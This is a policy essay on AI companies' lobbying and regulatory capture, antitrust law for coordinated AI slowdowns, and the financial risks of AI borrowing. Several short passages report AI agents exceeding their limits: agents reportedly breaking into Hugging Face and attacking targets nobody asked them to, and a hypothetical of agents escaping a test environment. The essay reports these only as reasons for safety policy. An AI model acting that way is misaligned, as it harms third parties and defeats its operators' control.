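Large companies have so far mostly won changes that weaken the rules. New York cut its maximum fines, which helps only the large developers that the law covers, and Anthropic's leaked bill would let evaluators work without a license. A lab that wanted to shut out newcomers would have little reason to make testing easier for everyone. The bill looks more like an attempt to get a federal law that Anthropic could accept.

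### What the lobbying records show

The AI labs spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing faster. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter alone (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)).

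OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), almost the same as the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025.

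Lobbying disclosures can't settle the argument about regulatory capture, because a company must report how much it spent and which issues its lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter. Export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not the company believes the controls make the world safer.

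Election spending is better evidence of what the companies want, because the groups that receive the money back particular candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger rules, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

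In one New York race, groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million to support Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked him, and he lost. Anthropic's donations show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though that side may well have more.

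The Bores race counts against the simplest version of the claim that large AI companies support safety rules to hold back smaller competitors, because the RAISE Act puts its main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and mostly exempts start-ups. The law could still help Anthropic against a large rival that had spent less on safety. But a safety law is also meant to make careless labs take precautions that others already take, so such an advantage is weak evidence of bad motives.

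### The dispute over open-weight models

Safety and commercial interest are hardest to separate in the argument over open-weight models, which became urgent when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, that open models give American developers and security teams more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that giving everyone powerful AI would protect against control by a few companies and governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and tighter limits on chips and distillation but did not support a general ban on open models, according to Axios.

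Each of these positions suits its author's business. Stigler observed that airlines lobbied for airport subsidies, since better airports help sell flights, and that butter producers wanted to suppress margarine. Free models help Nvidia as airports help airlines, because people need chips to run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a good free model competes with its product as margarine competes with butter. Good free models also limit how much any rule could raise prices, so removing them would make regulatory capture far more profitable.

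The safety argument is still strong. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them or cut them off. Epoch AI found that a Chinese open-weight model could produce working browser attacks for about $1,000 each, so the danger is already practical. Huang is right that defenders can use the same models, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

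Amodei also argues that open models only partly prevent a concentration of power, because training and running them takes a lot of computing power. He is right about training, but many companies can host the same open model and compete on price, whereas a lab controls the price of its closed model.

Whether a restriction protects the public or mainly protects the labs depends on whom it would stop. If Congress barred American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, law-abiding customers would go back to American labs, but criminals would keep their copies. The ban might keep hidden flaws in those models out of important systems, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the models to hack.

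The safety case is better for testing American open-weight models before release, since nobody can recall them afterward. But while stronger Chinese models are free to download, blocking an American one would do little to stop attackers and would make American start-ups more dependent on Chinese models or closed labs.

Limits on chips and distillation might slow the Chinese developers themselves, so these limits address a larger part of the danger. They would also weaken some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, and Anthropic's motives can't be inferred from the policy.

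The fairest approach is probably to set the same limit on dangerous abilities for open and closed models, and to test open models with their safeguards removed, since users can remove them. More open models might fail, but that would reflect a real difference in risk. Open-weight developers can also try to reduce a model's dangerous abilities before release instead of keeping it closed. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, though the effect was modest.

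### How to recognize capture

Salop and Scheffman give three conditions for an exclusionary strategy: the leading company profits, its rivals suffer and consumers lose. A useful safety rule could also meet all three. For example, keeping a rival's dangerous model off the market might raise prices and still be justified. The conditions are a good start, but it also helps to ask whether another rule would protect people just as well with less harm to competition.

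| What to check | Suggests capture | Suggests honest regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs | A small, low-risk developer pays as much as a large lab | Costs rise with a developer's size or a model's danger |
| Control of the tests | Labs vote on tests that their rivals must pass | Labs give advice, and independent experts decide |
| Stage covered | Only release | Training and internal use as well |
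| Results after a few years | Newcomers wait longer than large labs for the same review | New labs keep entering, and the regulator sometimes stops a large one |

Control of the tests is the hardest of these to get right. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast and companies know much more than officials, who then turn to them for expertise. The industry would fund Hassabis's standards body, so Congress would need to make sure that the labs could not choose its leaders or write its tests.

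Congress could also learn something about the large labs' motives by offering free government tests to small and open-weight developers. This would remove much of the large labs' cost advantage without making the tests easier, so a lab that opposed it would have trouble giving a safety reason.

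## May rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Rival AI companies may usually share safety findings and develop common tests. An agreement to slow down together would be much riskier under current antitrust law, even if the companies believed it would prevent a disaster. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a waiver so that rivals could hold certain safety talks. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down.

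### Why a lab might not slow down alone

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to faster rivals, whose models remain as dangerous as before. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, by the end of a six-month pause, the lab's rivals would have models that could handle tasks almost three times as long as at the start.

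Anthropic made a similar argument in a June essay about AI that could design its own successor. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it thought a pause by one company would mainly change who was ahead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds the example of a 2023 open letter in which tens of thousands of people asked every lab to pause training for six months. No lab paused. This is only modest evidence that the labs were afraid to slow down alone, because some of them disagreed with the letter. Amodei, for example, has written that a pause made little sense in 2023.

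Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The scores in the version below are invented. Lab A's score comes first, and a higher score is better for the lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

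If lab B slows down, lab A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both labs race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

A promise alone doesn't solve this, because each lab still gains a point by breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab half the time, and the penalty costs it P points. Cheating on a lab that keeps its promise then earns an average of

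4 − 0.5 × P,

which is less than 3 only if the penalty is more than 2 points. A workable agreement therefore needs inspections and a real penalty.

The table assumes that each lab chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and would rather win the race alone than share a slowdown. Executives who feared losing control of their own model might score racing alone at 2 instead of 4. Each lab would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections without penalties might be enough to create that trust. Labs also sometimes hold back temporarily on their own. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April.

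The table also leaves out everyone except the two labs. If "slows down" became "keeps prices high" and "races" became "cuts prices", the same table would describe a price-fixing cartel. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in that dilemma, because customers benefit when companies compete. So the racing argument explains why labs want to coordinate, but it can't show that the public should let them. Whether the public should depends on how much danger a slowdown would prevent and what people would lose by waiting longer for better AI.

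Chinese labs are a further problem, because an agreement among American companies would not bind them. Suppose the American labs cut their pace in half and the Chinese labs did not slow down at all. Raschka's estimate of a 93-day American lead would then last

93 ÷ 0.5 = 186 days,

or about six months. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the US lead, but he also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Both can be true only if the slowdown is mild, Chinese progress also slows, or China joins the agreement.

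### From the July statement to the October rebuff

The lab employees' petition of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools to slow AI development if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Its signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers reasoned that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A day later, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

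In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety asked the labs on 4 September to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The letter gave the labs no legal protection, because a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it has a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

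Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published his own plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

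- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

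Agreements between companies to limit progress are the main antitrust problem in this plan, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks and said governments needed only to permit the talks, not take part in them. Leaving officials out would be convenient for the labs, but an official in the room could notice if the companies moved from discussing biological weapons to discussing launch dates.

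Altman quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

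The same day, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would protect the leading labs from newcomers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two Senate Republicans also rejected the idea that day (Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*).

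Ferguson is right that the combination could be abused. But a binding rule can also make an antitrust exemption unnecessary, because if the law requires every lab to delay a dangerous model, the labs don't need to agree on a delay among themselves.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected that the AI industry should not police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on its terms. Anthropic would stay ahead if every lab halved its rate of progress, but smaller rivals could catch up if only the largest training runs faced a limit.

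In October the administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow waiver to allow talks. Some of the opposition may come from confusing permission to discuss a slowdown with permission to carry one out, which is a much larger concession.

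### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in federal court in Northern California on 18 September. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, triple damages and a court order to stop. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

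The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. As Stan explains, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

An agreement will be hard to prove from these statements. Altman may only have been expressing an opinion when he said he agreed with Amodei. Giving evaluators a desk doesn't reduce what a company sells. Lehane's remark is better evidence because he confirmed that three of the four companies had worked together privately, but that work may have been limited to safety testing. Musk's three-word post is much weaker evidence against SpaceXAI.

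The racing argument could hurt the defendants. When a company does something that would make sense only if its rivals did the same, courts may treat this as a sign of a secret agreement. Lab employees have said publicly that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. If all four companies had then slowed down, the plaintiffs could have quoted those statements against them. But the labs kept releasing stronger models through the autumn, and the plaintiffs would have difficulty showing how much better those models would have been without the alleged agreement.

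The potential damages are still large enough to worry a company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month for a year and that a jury thought the slowdown had cost them 5% of the value. The damages would be

20 million × $240 × 5% = $240 million,

and the court would triple that to $720 million. As of 3 October, no court had certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

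### Four agreements under the Sherman Act

A lab that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only agreements. An agreement between rivals is much easier to defend if a court applies the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically.

Sharing safety findings is the easiest kind of agreement to defend. Suppose a lab learns that its agents can escape a test environment through a flaw in widely used software, and agrees with its rivals to exchange warnings about such flaws. Courts normally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, and a warning helps everyone make better products. The risk comes from commercial details. If the lab adds that the flaw will delay its next model until March, its rivals learn that they can compete less hard until then. The lab could leave out the date, or send the warning through an independent body that removes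 such details.

Common testing standards also usually come under the rule of reason. They help customers compare products, but companies can use them to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The safety concern was real, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court still refused to give the steel companies antitrust immunity in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Closed AI labs could similarly vote for a test that no open-weight model could pass.

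Labs should also keep the test separate from the decision to release a model. They can agree on how to measure hacking ability while each decides what to do with its own score, but an agreement not to sell any model that scores above 80 would limit what customers can buy.

Suppose five AI labs agreed not to release any model that could turn a published software fix into a working attack until users had had 60 days to install the fix. A plaintiff would call this joint delay an output restriction, which courts ordinarily condemn automatically. The labs could answer that their agreement covered one dangerous capability for a short time and left them free to compete on everything else.

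That answer might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, because teams must cooperate to have a league. But the NCAA still lost, and AI labs can sell models without cooperating.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a more detailed plan for a joint delay in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The pauses could be voluntary, agreed among the developers, triggered by a shared auditor or required by law. Felstead thinks the auditor version is easier to defend than a direct agreement if each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor. A court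 might still find an agreement among the developers if each signed only because it expected the others to sign.

A general slowdown is the hardest kind to defend. Labs that agreed to train fewer or weaker models across the board would be limiting competition in their main business. The labs could argue that courts automatically condemn only the types of agreement they have long experience with, and that an AI slowdown is new. Even if a court accepted that argument, the labs would still have to justify the slowdown under the rule of reason. Executives would also have to consider criminal law, since an individual who joins a plain output-fixing agreement can face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge people for an open agreement about safety, but a company's lawyers couldn't rule out charges.

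Antitrust enforcers have some reason to distrust agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. A badly designed agreement to slow AI could also delay improvements people need, such as better defenses against misuse.

### Why safety is a poor defense in court

The main obstacle to a safety defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition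 is itself harmful. The Court said an industry should take that kind of argument to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

The labs make a very similar argument when they say competition pushes them to release models before making them safe. But the engineers' ban covered every project, including simple ones where price competition was harmless, while a pause after a failed test would be much narrower. People hurt by an AI cyberattack may also never have bought anything from a lab, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI for reasons like these. But they seem like better reasons for Congress to change the law than for a judge to ignore a precedent that leaves the choice to Congress.

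The labs would do better to argue that an agreement creates competition. Many businesses might refuse to buy AI agents until they could tell from a trusted test which ones were secure, and a common test would then expand the market. This argument is a good defense of shared standards and might justify a short delay while the labs developed a test, but it does little to justify a general slowdown.

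The companies have much more freedom to ask for a law together. In the 1950s, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid companies from seeking legislation jointly, even to harm competitors. It later extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. Amodei and Altman may therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory slowdown. They can also argue that a public request for a waiver is protected lobbying, but the protection would not cover a private agreement they made while waiting for an answer.

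Antitrust law bars rival AI companies from slowing down together to pressure Congress. In the 1980s, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal.

### Ways to get permission

The labs have several ways to reduce their legal risk, but the easy ones protect them least.

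| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department review letter | Says whether the department plans to challenge an agreement | Does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing |
| FTC advisory opinion | Gives the FTC's view of a planned agreement | The FTC can withdraw it, and others can still sue |
| Registered standards body | Rule of reason, and no triple damages | Protects the body, not the companies taking part |
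| Cybersecurity information-sharing law | Exempts the sharing of cyber threat information | Does not cover competitive plans |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense against federal and state antitrust suits | The government must sponsor and supervise it |
| New statute | An exemption or a binding limit | Congress must pass it |

Review letters and advisory opinions suit agreements that are probably legal already, such as sharing findings. The agencies can answer quickly; in 2020 they promised to respond within seven days to requests about public health projects during the pandemic. But Ferguson's remarks and the "moat-digging" comment suggest that they would not approve a general slowdown. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI labs.

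The cybersecurity law, passed in 2015, would probably cover a warning about how agents broke into a company's network, but it would not cover most findings about biological weapons. Congress wrote it to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for short periods, so labs need to check that it is in force before they rely on it.

The Defense Production Act offers the strongest existing legal protection for joint action by companies. Officials must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. They supervise the companies' meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably work. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress passed it in 1950 mainly to increase production for defense, so using it to reduce the supply of AI would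 go beyond its main purpose. An agreement to protect power grids from AI hackers would fit the act much better.

The six signers of the White House accord of September agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not protect them from antitrust law, because encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defense from oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices high. Even a US exemption would not protect the labs abroad. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual antitrust exemptions in 2004.

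Some members of Congress have tried to create a narrow antitrust exemption. In July, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Adam Schiff of California backed a bill to protect labs that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. No such exemption was in force when the subscribers sued. An exemption for threat information would make it safer for labs to report a break-in but would not let them agree to slow down.

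### Guidance, an exemption or a law

Most of the antitrust experts in a November survey opposed a special exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but could use guidance from the agencies. "But please, no exemption," wrote one respondent, who nevertheless doubted that today's agencies would do better than Congress. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

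The Chamber chose the contributors, so this was not a representative poll. Guidance can explain which agreements are legal, but it can't legalize one that the courts would strike down, so experts who want guidance but no exemption are in effect leaving a general slowdown to Congress. One said so directly, preferring regulation in advance because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to be careful.

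Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, who are critics of monopoly power, reached a similar conclusion about the exemption. Their paper *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks that labs could use until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Rivals can already reduce the antitrust risk of such talks by setting the agenda in advance, bringing antitrust lawyers, publishing minutes and refusing to discuss prices, customers or release dates. Those precautions would allow a good deal of work on testing and security, but not an agreement on how fast to build new models.

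Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In November, Amodei moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Congress, instead of a few executives, would then decide how much progress to give up for safety. It would also have to define a speed limit clearly enough for a judge to tell when a lab had broken it. This is difficult because a lab can speed up by improving its research methods, without using more computing power.

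## Could AI companies become too big to fail?

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would cause so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it, as it did with several large financial companies in 2008. No AI lab is clearly in that position yet, but the labs, their suppliers and their lenders now depend on one another so heavily that a bad year for AI could hurt many other people. A drop in demand or a law that slowed frontier development would delay the revenue that AI companies need to pay for their data centers.

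Investors and bankers have quickly become worried about AI. In the autumn of 2025, 30% of the market contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a possible shock to the financial system, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The share rose to 50% in the spring of 2026 and 87% that autumn. The samples are very small, with the 87% representing 20 of 23 people, and respondents were naming risks, not estimating how likely a crash was.

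### Borrowing for data centers

Technology companies paid for much of the early AI boom out of profits, but in 2026 they borrowed heavily. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Fed's financial stability report of 13 November. Debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It made up about 31% of the year's new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023.

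Many of the companies' financial commitments don't count as debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. They have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused.

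Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data center, and a technology company rents it for five years. The company also guarantees that the building will be worth at least $8 billion when the lease ends. If AI demand has collapsed by then and the building is worth $5 billion, the company owes $3 billion. If it can't pay, the developer's lenders take the loss. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of this debt, so some of the losses would reach people's pensions and insurance policies.

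Private lending funds could also spread a panic, because they can't sell their loans quickly when investors ask for their money back. The New Arab reported that Apollo, Blackstone and several other managers had already limited withdrawals from such funds as investors grew nervous about private lending in general. The International Monetary Fund expected the damage to be contained.

The $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts is the most the companies could have to pay, not an estimate of losses. The total includes payments due years from now at their full value, and much of the money would buy computing power that the companies expect to use. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, worries that investors can't tell who would bear a loss. When prices fall, they may sell the bonds of sound companies along with those of weak ones.

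The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lending funds and the utilities that supply them with power. If they lost a tenth of it, the loss would be

$1 trillion × 10% = $100 billion.

In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite hypothetical losses of more than $550 billion. AI loans alone therefore seem unlikely to bring down the big banks, although a crash would cause other losses at the same time. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly judged that a fall in the value of AI assets would do little direct harm to euro area banks, but that losses could reach them through funds and other lenders they deal with.

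Whether borrowers can repay depends on how fast AI revenue grows. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali 2026), cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify about $5 trillion of planned investment. OpenAI earned $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion. But by August 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year, a tenth of the J.P. Morgan figure. The gap is still very large, but arguments based on 2025 revenue overstate it.

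### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chipmakers' investments in labs can create the same "circular spending" as the cloud partnerships. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. Investors may take those sales as evidence of strong demand, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The ECB warns that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

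If the lab then failed, the chipmaker would lose its stake and a large customer, and it might also have to pay the lab's lenders. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), chipmakers sometimes guarantee the resale value of chips that a lender has to seize and sell. Such a guarantee is most likely to cost the chipmaker money when many labs are in trouble and a large number of used chips are for sale.

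Something similar happened in the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their equipment, and when those customers went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales. Ramzanali says suppliers have long lent to their customers, but buying shares in them on this scale appears to be new. Shares are safer than loans in one respect, because a lab doesn't have to repay its shareholders and so can't default to them in a bad year. The guarantees are more dangerous, since they can require the supplier to pay out cash in the middle of a crash.

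In the spring of 2026, the IMF said that a pullback in AI investment would hurt companies that rely on circular financing, but that the effect on overall financial stability appeared modest. The Fed's November figures are newer and show much heavier borrowing, so the IMF's judgment may need updating.

### A fall in a few stocks

People who have never bought an AI stock may own several through an index fund. The IMF calculated in October 2025 that seven companies made up 33% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and said this concentration was well above that of the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). If those seven stocks lost half their value and the others didn't change, the index would fall by

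33% × 50% = 16.5%.

A crash confined to AI might do less damage than that, because the seven include Apple and Tesla, which depend less directly on AI. But other stocks would probably fall too. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Households would then spend less, and companies with no connection to AI would lose sales and lay people off.

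A stock crash does not have to become a banking crisis. The Nasdaq index lost about 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the United States had a recession, but large banks did not collapse as they did in 2008. Most shareholders had not borrowed to buy their shares, so their losses did not lead to defaults. Hedge funds do borrow. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that their borrowing relative to their own money is the highest since the data began in 2013. This borrowing is concentrated in a small number of funds. If lenders demanded their money back, those funds would have to sell other assets to raise cash, which could spread the losses to markets unrelated to AI.

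### Banks that rely on the same models

Financial companies could also get into trouble by using AI, even if the AI companies were healthy. In a speech in Milan on 16 November, Barr warned that traders who rely on AI models could behave like a herd, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He was concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If a hundred funds use similar models to interpret the same bad news, they may all try to sell the same bonds within minutes and find no buyers.

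AI agents could also speed up bank runs. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, mostly by hand. Agents that watch for rumors and immediately move their owners' savings could shorten such a run from hours to minutes. The bank would fail even though each customer was acting sensibly. Barr pointed out that banks may not be able to check whether a customer authorized the agent.

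Companies that rely on the same AI supplier could also suffer outages at the same time. If hundreds of banks used one model to detect fraud, a failure at its developer could force all of them to choose between blocking payments and letting fraud through. The ECB lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks of AI.

There is much less evidence here than for debt. Neither the Fed's survey nor Barr's warnings gives figures on how many banks depend on each model or how easily they could switch. Regulators could collect that information without any new theory of AI risk, and until they do, it is hard to say how serious the danger is. Using several labs' models would protect a bank against an outage, but it might do little to prevent herding if the models were trained on much the same data.

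### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. She meant a guarantee, under which taxpayers repay a lender if the borrower doesn't. Lenders charge lower interest on guaranteed loans. If a guarantee reduced the interest on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $400 million a year, and the public would take on the risk of default that the lender would otherwise have charged extra to bear.

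Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not want guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip plants.

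In a letter nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip plants to AI data centers. This doesn't contradict the retraction, since a tax credit is a subsidy rather than a rescue, but it does show that OpenAI was already seeking public help with the cost of its buildings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the administration whether it was planning to use public money to protect OpenAI and other AI companies.

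Sacks's argument works if a single lab fails because it was badly run. Its customers would move to a competitor and its engineers would find other jobs. The argument is weaker for a general crash, in which investors stop funding every lab at once and the labs' suppliers have to honor their guarantees. His promise also isn't binding. Officials who refuse in advance to rescue a company may change their minds when they see what its collapse would do, and lenders know this.

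Existing law supports part of his promise. Since 2010, Congress has barred the Fed from making emergency loans to save a single company, so the Fed could not lend to OpenAI alone. It can still set up a program open to many companies, as it did in 2020, when it bought corporate bonds, including some of Apple's, to calm the market during the pandemic. A similar program in an AI crash could help the largest technology companies without being labeled a bailout.

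Opponents of bailouts have tried to prepare their proposals before a crash. Ramzanali argues that Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies and their lenders, and that the public should get something, such as shares, in return for any relief Congress does give. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer also urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts. Meanwhile, the government has discussed owning stakes in healthy AI labs, which would give it a financial reason to save them later. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had begun to model scenarios that include disappointing results from AI.

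### Would a crash make the largest companies larger?

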